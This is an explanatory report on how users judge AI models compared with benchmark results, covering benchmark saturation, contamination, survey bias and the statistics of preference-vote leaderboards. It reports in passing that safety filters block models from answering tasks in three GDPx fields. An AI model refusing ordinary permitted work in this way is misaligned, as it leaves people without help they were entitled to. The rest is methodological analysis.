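# How users judge AI models in daily use, and how their judgements compare with benchmark scores

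## What benchmarks measure and what users judge

Large language models write text and, increasingly, carry out work on a computer. Developers and researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that every model faces the same conditions. People who use the models every day judge them on their own work and by their own standards, and their judgements often differ from the published scores.

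In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and reviewers compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The two models scored nearly the same on benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra's score as 166 and Fable's as 164. Improvado, a marketing-software company that also compared the models, cites a score of 53 for both on another index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

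Users disagreed about GPT-6 Astra. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes going back to paying for OpenAI's agent software because Astra was much better at operating a computer. The newsletter review *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* praised Astra's writing and designs, but reported that Fable did better on complicated apps and that Astra kept adding text and buttons the task did not need.

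Both verdicts are consistent with the index. The two models nearly tie overall but have opposite strengths. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics tests, while Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. The average of the two scores is of little use to someone who builds apps all day. Neither sub-score covers computer use, which was Jozefiak's reason for switching.

### How a benchmark produces a score

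SWE-bench Verified is a coding test that OpenAI published in 2024 and that soon became standard in announcements of new models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes a change to the code. A program then runs tests that the model has never seen. Some of them failed before the fix and should now pass, while the others passed before and must still pass. The model earns the point only if every test passes.

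Write $x_i = 1$ for a solved problem and $x_i = 0$ for a failed one. The score is the plain average over the $n$ problems:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The problems are only a sample of the bugs that could have been chosen, so the average has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For a model that solves 80% of 500 problems, that is 1.8 percentage points. Two such models need to differ by about five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and developers often promote new models on smaller gaps. The required difference is somewhat smaller if the models are compared problem by problem.

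Other benchmarks need people to score the results. Epoch AI gives models tasks drawn from its own office work and checks each result against a rubric, a list of things a good result must contain. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the share of rubric items that each model met. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built on freelance projects, evaluators compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the model did at least as well.

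The choice of scoring rule can change how models rank. GDPx, a November 2026 benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) publish two GDPx leaderboards (public rankings of models). One covers all fields, and the other drops the three fields in which safety filters sometimes block a model from answering. The second also gives partial credit in law and finance, where the default is all or nothing. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues think either leaderboard can be defended as the correct one.

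In a preference vote, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks one. The user supplies both the task and the standard for judging it, so there is no fixed task set or answer key. The vote compares the two answers but doesn't show whether either was good. Sites that collect thousands of votes turn them into ratings and use those to rank models. Haldar, in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, argues that much of what people ask of language models can't be scored any other way, because success is not clearly defined. One company wants summaries that stress certain points, another wants them within a certain length, and a general test of summarising can't account for each company's requirements.

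### Why a good score can be a poor guide to daily use

Once the strongest models all score near the top of a test, it no longer helps anyone choose between them. Researchers call this saturation. Several models score above 90% on MMLU, a long-used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a result on it. In its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also describes two newer tests as saturated, with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

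*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were saturated more often. The paper counts a benchmark as saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score anyone has observed. It divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get $R$, then computes an index $e^{-R^2}$, which approaches 1 as the leaders' scores converge.

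Akhtar and colleagues' ranking of which benchmarks are more worn out than others is fairly reliable, but their finding that half are worn out is less so. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they put the square root of $n$ where the usual formula has $n$, which makes the assumed noise much larger. On a 500-task test where the leader scores 80% and the fifth model 75%, their index is 0.85, which is "high" on their scale. The usual formula would give 0.03, or "low". When they compared the two formulas, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category.

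Saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task. Users with such tasks can choose among the leading models on other grounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly says that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that which style one prefers is a matter of taste.

A very hard test can also fail to separate the top models. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. With 206 equally weighted tasks, the standard error of that 2.9-point gap could be as large as 3.8 points.

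Contamination can also inflate benchmark scores. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, and if that text includes a benchmark's tasks and solutions, a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. OpenAI used one model to try to elicit details of SWE-bench Verified from three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or specific wording from the task.

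OpenAI's reviewers also examined 138 problems that a strong earlier model had not solved consistently, and found 59.4% of them flawed. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Such tests favor models that have seen the original fix and therefore know the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the release notes of the software it was repairing. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, which would limit a model that had not seen the fixes to roughly 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so nearly all the remaining gains would have to come from remembering fixes.

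In February 2026, OpenAI told developers to move to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where leaks were rarer. Within eight months, the best result on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the new tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew its advice. If that estimate is right, the top model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the test. Some of those passes may have an innocent explanation, since one common defect was a test lax enough to accept an incomplete fix. But none of them is good evidence that the model will repair a private codebase it has never seen, which is what a working programmer wants to know.

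Even a clean, discriminating test leaves out the harness, which is the software around a model that every user encounters, such as its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), memory handling and default settings. The same model can behave quite differently in two harnesses. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 relied on an adapter that carried the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The older models on OpenAI's chart had run under less favourable conditions. MindStudio grants that using the adapter may fairly represent the finished product, if the product works that way, but the comparison with the older models is less fair.

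The Remote Labor Index has a similar problem. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, but the newer models in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also had stronger supporting software, and the headline figures do not show how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the software.

A benchmark score depends on the settings a model runs at as well as on the model itself. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, but O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that tasks took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54, with more than four minutes before the first word appeared. Few people would accept that wait in a chat window. Those who use the model at a faster setting are judging performance that the score does not measure.

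### What users judge

Vibe-testing is the informal counterpart of a benchmark. Users try a model on their own prompts or tasks and judge it by their own criteria. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that found the habit widespread among technical users. The paper stresses that users personalise both what they ask (the type of task, the background supplied, how much to leave vague) and how they judge the response (clarity, tone, fit with the rest of their work). Two people can therefore run the same prompt on two models, agree that both answers are correct, and still prefer different models.

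Such a test records a user's opinion of how much a model helped, which can differ from how much it actually helped. Perceived helpfulness is how much a user reports that a model helped. Measured benefit is the change in time, accuracy or quality that the model causes, measured without asking the user's opinion. If a lawyer drafts a contract with a model and says it saved an hour, that is perceived helpfulness. To find the measured benefit, someone would have to time the drafting of comparable contracts with and without the model, and have a colleague check them for errors.

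The sense of being understood is a user's feeling that the model grasped what they meant or felt, whether or not it did. This feeling can make the model seem more helpful even when its work is no different. A user may also not feel understood when the model interprets the request correctly but answers in a cold or bureaucratic way.

Time affects all of these. A novelty effect is a temporary rise in interest or ratings because something is new. Jozefiak published his praise of Astra about a week after first using it, so the praise may partly reflect novelty. Ratings can also rise with familiarisation, the period in which a user learns what a tool does well and how to work with it, so a first impression may be too low as easily as too high.

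### Reliability, validity and the questions to answer

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Its validity is how well it captures what people use it to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, the SWE-bench test that requires an unmentioned function name will reject the same good repair every time it runs.

A language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so repeated testing matters a good deal. The company Mercor (2026) publishes APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work that runs each task four times and reports both the share solved at least once and the share solved every time. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task would solve 99.8% of the tasks at least once ($1 - 0.2^4$) but only 41% all four times ($0.8^4$). GPT-6 Astra had the highest share solved every time on APEX-Agents,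 56.3%, though some rivals solved more tasks at least once. Which figure matters more to a user depends on whether they can check the work and try again.

Validity is harder to establish because it depends on what one wants to conclude. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on tests of paid work to go along with real usefulness, but they warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that a model could take over a whole job. On Epoch's own office tasks, the leading models met 65% of the rubric, and Hong and colleagues note that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The 65% may be an accurate average, but it is a bad estimate of how much work a user can hand over.

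The same tests apply to users' judgements. Haldar suggests that any company with human ratings should have its senior staff review a sample, and predicts that they will disagree with the raters and with one another. Such disagreement could mean that the ratings are mostly noise, or that people want different things and each is right about what suits them. These explanations call for opposite responses, and an average rating does not show which is correct.

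Kan and colleagues argue that online opinion of AI models reflects how pleasant they are to work with. GPT-6.2 Astra leads their benchmark but is unpopular on Twitter, which they attribute to most commentators not having problems hard enough to show its advantage. They agree with the commentators that the model is "extremely unpleasant". Even if they are right about what online opinion reflects, pleasantness may matter to someone who spends eight hours a day with a model, particularly if the model is irritating because it has to be corrected.

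Only studies that return to the same users can show whether their judgements last. Most of the available evidence comes from a single date, so it can't show whether people now rely more on their own experience and less on benchmarks than they used to, as is commonly believed. Showing a trend requires asking similar people the same question at different dates. Tests that no longer distinguish between models, or whose questions have leaked into training data, would give people good reason to make this shift.

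## What users say they test and value

In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, people who vibe-test models said they mostly use tasks from their own work. The survey recruited 51 unpaid volunteers through posts on X, Reddit and similar sites. Of these, 92% used AI tools daily. When asked about their background, 24 called themselves AI or machine-learning experts, 24 called themselves technical, and three chose "somewhat technical".

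In this group, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, 14% were not sure and 4% said no. When they test, 73% try tasks from their own workflow and 65% compare answers from different models. About half look at tone or personality, and 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how the model responds.

When testing models, half of users improvise their prompts each time, 18% have a "golden prompt" (a single test they always use to assess a new model), and only 10% keep a consistent set of prompts. Users who improvise are comparing a new model on one task with their memory of an older model on a different task, so they can mistake an easier task for a better model.

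When asked what matters most in a response, with several answers allowed, 92% of the volunteers chose correctness, 59% clarity and structure, 41% fit with their workflow, and 33% tone. Stability, handling of ambiguity and conciseness were each chosen by about a fifth or less. These users put most weight on correctness, which most benchmarks also score, but they want answers to be correct on their own tasks. Asked what benchmarks fail to measure, 61% chose workflow fit, 41% style and 34% ambiguity.

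In the survey, 38 of the 44 people who answered the question (86%) said they had "ever found that a model felt significantly better or worse" than its scores suggested. A person who had tried twenty models needed to remember only one such case to say yes. The volunteers also rated how closely their impressions usually match published results, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely). Half of those who answered chose 5 or 6, and fewer than a quarter chose 2 or 3. Most of them seem to find benchmarks a fair guide, with some exceptions that they remember.

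Itzhak and colleagues point out that the qualities people say benchmarks miss are largely the ones they test for themselves. The questionnaire may have caused some of that match. Before the first question, volunteers read that the study concerned behaviour "not captured by standard benchmarks". They also read a list of things a vibe-tester might notice, including usefulness for one's workflow, clarity, tone and handling of ambiguity. The same items then appeared among the answers they could tick. An open question before any such list would have better tested what people notice unprompted.

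### What reviewers look for in public comparisons

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube videos, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and judge the result in qualitative terms. They searched for phrases such as "feels" and "I prefer", and excluded reports that discussed only benchmark scores. The collection can therefore show what reviewers pay attention to when they judge by feel, but not how many reviewers judge that way. Some reviewers criticised benchmarks in their titles, such as "AI leaderboards cannot predict user satisfaction".

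The researchers used two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they chose by vibe-testing, to find test cases in the reports. A test case is a passage in which someone judges a model on a specific task by a subjective standard. For each case, the two models recorded a quotation, the task, the models being compared and the words of praise or complaint. The researchers then checked the cases by hand and removed false positives, such as general opinions not tied to a task.

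The models and the researchers then drew up separate lists of recurring qualities and merged them, so that "Answer Clarity" and "Clear Output", for example, both became clarity. Using the merged list, a model labelled every case again and had to quote the words that justified each label. The last step was a search for cases that fitted no category and categories that had no cases. Because language models helped to propose, apply and check the categories, a blind spot that the models share could go unnoticed in all three steps. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis remains subjective.

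They ended up with two groups of dimensions, which they later used to spell out the preferences of four fictional users in an experiment. The seven input dimensions describe the test a user sets:

- the type of task
- how demanding it is
- whether it has a real-world setting
- what role or audience the prompt specifies
- how much it leaves unsaid
- how tightly it constrains the answer
- whether it supplies reference material, such as a document or code

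The output dimensions describe how the user judges the answer. They include correctness, clarity, tone and workflow fit, which also appear in the survey. They also include cognitive load (how tiring the answer is to follow) and friction (how much the model gets in the way of what the user is trying to do). Four more are handling of ambiguity, reliability across repeated runs, trustworthiness (including whether refusals are justified) and anthropomorphism (how human the exchange feels). The eleventh, comparison setup, covers how the user ran the test, such as side by side or with repeats. It fits awkwardly in this group because it describes the method, not the answer.

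*I just tested Grok vs. DeepSeek with 7 prompts*, from the technology site Tom's Guide, illustrates the dimensions. Its first prompt is "Explain quantum computing to a 10-year-old, using an analogy about pizza." The task type is explanation, and the task is fairly small because it covers one concept. The prompt specifies an audience and one constraint, the pizza analogy. It includes no reference material and doesn't specify the length or how much physics to cover.

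The reviewer gave both models the same prompt and preferred DeepSeek, mostly for its clarity and tone. Its "magic pizza box" was easier to picture than Grok's "magical oven", and its emojis seemed friendly. Another reason, closer to correctness, was that Grok never explained superposition, the ability of a quantum system to be in a combination of states, and attributed the computer's speed to "special tricks". A physics teacher might give this reason the most weight, or might dislike the magic in both answers. One answer from each model can't show whether the reviewer would reliably prefer DeepSeek on this prompt.

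Readers of such comparisons also have to trust that the reviewer tested the right model. In a forum thread on another article from the same site, *I tested ChatGPT o3-mini vs DeepSeek R1 vs Qwen 2.5* (2025), a reader objected that the tester had used DeepSeek's V3 model instead of R1. R1 ran only if the user switched on a setting, and the screenshots lacked the "Thinking" section that R1 displays. If the reader was right, the article's verdict on R1 was based on tests of V3.

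### Developer surveys of sentiment and trust

Much larger surveys repeat some of their questions every year. The best known comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 2025 it asked, "How favorable is your stance on using AI tools" in development work, and 60% of the 33,412 people who answered were favourable or very favourable (Stack Overflow, 2025). A year later the figure was 62% of 14,428 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Prosus (2024), the site's owner, published earlier figures.

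| Year | Favourable towards AI tools | Trust the accuracy of AI output |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77% | 42% |
| 2024 | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | 62% | different question |

The small rise in 2026 is hard to interpret because the answer option "Favorable" was changed to "Somewhat favorable". The share choosing "Very favorable" rose from 23% to 32%. Developers may have become more enthusiastic, or some who would have chosen "Favorable" may have picked "Very favorable" because the plain option was gone. The new label could also have drawn in lukewarm people who would not have called themselves favourable before. The share with an unfavourable view hardly changed, from 20% to 22%.

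The 2024 and 2025 surveys used the same question, "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools", again with reference to development work. The share who trusted it somewhat or highly fell by ten points, and in 2025 more people distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it, among 33,244 answers. A new neutral option can't explain the fall, because Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) already lists one, which 27% chose. The company's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) nevertheless suggests that a neutral option introduced in 2025 redistributed some answers.

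For 2026 the company reports that trust leapt from 31% to 87%. The question had become "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", and 14,304 people chose from a new set of answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
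| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 1% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI under any condition. Someone who trusts only what they can easily check might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Counting only those who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%. Neither figure can be compared with the earlier ones, so the trust series ends in 2025.

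The new answers are still more informative than the old scale, because they show what trust depends on. For nearly half of these developers, it depends on whether they can check the work. That fits with the biggest complaint of the year before, when 66% of 31,476 respondents said they had encountered "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". Catching the errors in such answers takes effort, which a benchmark that marks each task pass or fail does not measure.

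Frequent users are more positive than others. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users are positive and links the more positive mood to increased use. Experience may well win people over, but people who dislike the tools are also likely not to use them every day, and a survey at one date can't separate the two effects. The same problem affects the company's smaller survey on learning, *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), in which 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users named lack of trust as a barrier.

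Most of these questions are about "AI tools" in general. A question in the 2026 survey about which models people want to keep using comes closer to comparing them. Similar numbers of respondents use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but slightly more want to stay with Anthropic's. That judgement is based on experience, but the published summary doesn't include people's reasons for it.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

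All of these surveys depend on people choosing to take part, which distorts the results when the choice is related to the answer. Suppose a share $p$ of a population holds some view, and those people are $k$ times as likely as everyone else to respond. The survey will then find the view in a share

$$\frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}$$

of its respondents. If half the population holds the view and its holders are twice as likely to respond, the survey finds 67%. More respondents don't help, because the formula doesn't contain the sample size.

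Itzhak and colleagues' questionnaire was titled "Vibe-Testing AI Systems", which may have attracted people who already vibe-test. If only half of the technical users who saw the invitation had ever vibe-tested a model, but they were a little under five times as likely to respond as the rest, 82% of respondents would have vibe-tested, as reported. The real ratio is unknown, so the survey is better evidence of how committed vibe-testers test models than of how common they are.

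Stack Overflow's survey is more likely to reach frequent visitors to the site, because the company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). In 2026 the company also encouraged respondents to share the survey "on whatever platform people are on now" (Stack Overflow, *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only*, 2026). But AI is drawing people away from the site, and 64% of respondents in 2026 said they visit less for simple questions. The survey may therefore be least likely to reach the developers who are happiest asking a model.

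The number of responses has also fallen steeply, from over 65,000 in 2024 to 49,009 in 2025 (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026) and 30,903 in 2026. Only 47% of the 2026 respondents answered the question about sentiment, compared with 68% the year before. If the people who skipped it were tired of hearing about AI, the results would overstate enthusiasm for it. This bias and the one from falling visits work in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown, so a two-point rise is too small to mean much. The fall from 77% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 is harder to attribute to these biases.

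Weighting can correct part of the bias in who responds. The software-tool company JetBrains surveyed 24,534 developers for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) and weighted the answers by geography, employment, programming language and use of its own products. If a country supplies twice its proper share of respondents, each of them counts half as much. In its notes on method, JetBrains (2025) also describes multiplying one over-represented group's share by 0.9. Such corrections work only if the people who answered resemble the people in the same group who didn't. JetBrains can adjust for country because it knows roughly how many developers live in each one. It can't adjust for how many developers enjoy talking about AI, because there is no comparable figure for that.

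Survey answers about simple facts of use are probably more reliable than opinions. *Results from the 2025 Go Developer Survey* (Kulesza, 2026) describes another survey of programmers, in which most of the 5,379 Go users who responded were also using AI tools. These surveys reveal little about people outside software. A teacher who uses a chatbot to write letters to parents may care more about tone than a programmer does, and may never have seen a benchmark score.

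### Do people rely on experience more than they used to?

The vibe-testing survey ran only once, so it can't show change over time. It does show that people in this group test models informally and also know about benchmarks: 47% knew the published scores of the models they use, and another 43% knew them somewhat. Many of them probably use scores to decide which models to try, and their own tasks to decide which one to keep.

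Stack Overflow's figures cover several years, but they measure attitudes rather than methods of evaluation. The company writes that among students "initial novelty is giving way to pragmatic evaluation", citing a fall in favourable views among people learning to code from 72% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. Students could have become less favourable because they met more wrong answers, or because they expected more, without changing how they judge a model.

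The share of users who go by experience can rise without anyone losing faith in benchmarks, because the mix of users can change. If programmers chose models exactly as they did three years ago, partly by benchmark, and millions of people who had never heard of benchmarks started using chatbots, that share would rise although nobody had changed their habits.

Asking one question every year would settle most of this: "The last time you chose an AI model for regular use, what influenced you most?" The options would be trying the model oneself, published scores or rankings, someone's recommendation, price, and having no choice because an employer or an app had already decided. The question asks about one recent decision because people can recall that better than a general habit. The wording and options would have to stay the same, and the survey would have to sample randomly from all adults who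 use AI. To reliably detect a five-percentage-point change from around 50%, each year's survey would need about 1,600 people who had made such a choice. Surveying some of the same people each year would show whether a change came from existing users changing their minds or from new users joining.

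## Preference votes and the differences between users that an average hides

In a preference vote, people choose between two answers instead of saying what they value, as they would in a survey. The best-known voting site is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors may continue the conversation before they choose an answer, declare a tie or reject both. The site labels the answers "Model A" and "Model B" and reveals the models' names only after the vote. This keeps reputation out of the vote unless the voter recognises a model's style or asks the model who made it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that discards conversations containing that question, which make up less than 4% of votes.

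### From votes to a ranking

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for this by comparing each result with the result that the ratings predicted. If models $a$ and $b$ have ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, the expected score of $a$ is

$$E_a = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

After the vote, the rating of $a$ changes to

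$$R_a + K(S_a - E_a)$$

where $S_a$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one vote can move a rating. The rating of $b$ moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Take $K = 32$, with $a$ rated 1000 and $b$ rated 1100. The expected score of $a$ is 0.36, so $a$ gains 20.5 points from a win and drops 11.5 after a loss.

Elo results depend on the order of the votes. If two models start at 1000 and each beats the other once, the model that won the later vote finishes about three points ahead. That makes sense for a chess player whose form changes, but not for a fixed model. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, therefore follows Arena in using the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. Each model gets a strength $\beta$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

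$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\beta_a}{\beta_a + \beta_b}$$

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 75 of 100. If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 3 and A's is 4.5. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time ($4.5/5.5$), even though no votes compared the two directly. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, where A would be 70 points above B, and B 191 points above C.

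Giving each model a single strength can hide large differences between users. If half of all voters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the two models get equal strengths, as they would if nobody could tell them apart. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes more generally that a single Bradley-Terry fit treats real differences between users as noise around a ranking that everyone shares.

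### Do personal rankings differ from the overall one?

Few users cast enough votes for an individual ranking. Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, therefore selected the 115 users with at least 25 votes from a public dataset of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users. The votes and the 20 models date from 2023, so the results don't show what anyone thinks of current models.

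For each user, Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models that the user had judged and compared that order with the overall ranking. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlation was 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley-Terry. They conclude that the leaderboard bears little relation to most users' preferences and is "actively misleading for model selection". *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites the 0.04 figure as evidence that human rankings depend on who votes.

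But both averages come from the same votes by the same people, so the gap between them must come from the methods rather than from differences in taste. Small samples affect both averages.

A rough calculation illustrates how much noise to expect. The users sent 59 different prompts on average. If that means about 59 votes, and each vote involves two of the 20 models, each model appears about six times. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 6} \approx 0.20$. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. Then even a user who agreed perfectly with the overall ranking would, on average, show a correlation of only about

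$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2 + 0.20^2}} = 0.6$$

A correlation of 0.43 looks like substantial agreement against that ceiling. For a user with 25 votes, the ceiling falls to about 0.43. This calculation is only an illustration, because the figure of 0.15 is an assumption, and ties and unequal opponents would change the result somewhat. It does show that a correlation well below 1 is weak evidence of unusual tastes.

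Bradley-Terry has a further problem with small samples. If a model has won every comparison, raising its strength always makes the votes more likely, so the best estimate is infinite. A model that has lost every comparison has an estimated strength of zero. In practice the software stops at some extreme number that depends on its settings. A model that won its only two votes can then rank above one that won nine out of ten. All-win and all-loss records are common when there are few votes. Among equally good models with three comparisons each and no ties, a quarter would have won or lost all three. Elo avoids this problem because a single vote can move a rating by at most 32 points.

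Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that the gap arises because Bradley-Terry picks up individual preferences, while Elo smooths them towards the aggregate. However, a personal Elo rating uses only that user's votes. Any smoothing pulls the models towards the starting score of 1000, which is the same for every model and so can't create agreement with the overall ranking.

Instability may not explain the whole gap either. Undefeated models are more often good than bad, so even unstable estimates should agree somewhat with the overall order. An average as low as 0.04 may also reflect how the software handled the extreme cases.

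A split-half check would help settle whether individual users have stable tastes of their own. The researcher divides each user's votes at random into two halves, ranks the models from each half, and correlates the two rankings. If the two rankings agree much better with each other than with the overall ranking, the user has stable preferences that the leaderboard misses. If they agree no better, there is no sign of a distinct personal taste. Gârbacea and colleagues report no such check. Their confidence intervals show that the average over users is precise, but not whether any one user's ranking is. The check also needs data that link votes to voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) used Arena data without that link and had to treat every vote as a separate user.

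Gârbacea and colleagues offer one sign that personal rankings are more than noise. They predicted each user's Elo ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts, with 35% less error than assigning everyone the average ratings. But they tested the predictor on only 18 users and chose its design based on its results for those same users.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, have stronger evidence that tastes differ. They fitted one statistical model to about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, instead of ranking models for each user. It allows users to differ in how much they value accuracy, length, tables and other features of an answer. A language model scored each answer's accuracy. Accuracy mattered most to voters, but users varied widely in how much weight they gave it and in their tastes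 for length and formatting.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers, and compared it with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample. The service would win 54% of the time if it considered only the prompt, and 65% if it also knew the user's tastes. The version that knew users' tastes chose models with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 on the Artificial Analysis index against 70 for Gemini. No real users voted on the service's choices, and the win rates are forecasts from the fitted statistical model, which assumes that most tastes follow a bell curve.

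In the simulation, 40 votes were enough to close 58% of the gap in user satisfaction between the two services, although 59 votes are barely enough to rank 20 models. A taste for short answers can be learned from fewer votes because every vote carries some information about it, whichever models wrote the answers, whereas only a few votes involve any particular model. Answers from the same model also vary a lot. Differences between models' averages accounted for just 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, so one good or bad answer is a poor guide to the model that wrote it.

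Another response is to change how the leaderboard combines votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a ranking whose top models represent groups with different preferences. Roughly, no large group of users should prefer some lower-ranked model to every model above it.

### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, addressed a common complaint: the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked higher than people's experience suggested, and Claude models ranked lower. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes its adjustment, which adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. With $b = \ln \beta$ for each model's strength and $\sigma$ for the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the probability becomes

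$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(b_a - b_b + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots)$$

Each $z$ measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, $z$ is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) therefore count as nearly equal, with a value of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. The style terms account for the votes that length and formatting can explain, and the strengths for the rest.

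Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS warns that the method can't fully separate style from substance. A model that reasons through a problem step by step may write a longer and better answer, and the adjustment could then penalise it for the reasoning. Randomly varying the length of otherwise similar answers would be a better test. The adjusted ranking also measures less of what users value than the original does, since a user who reads faster with headers and lists has a good reason to vote for them.

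Length also affects votes on other sites. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that interrupts ordinary chats to ask for votes. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with more careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could also explain the pattern.

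Tone also affects votes. In a later analysis, Arena used a language model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted for tone and emoji along with formatting, Grok-3 dropped in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

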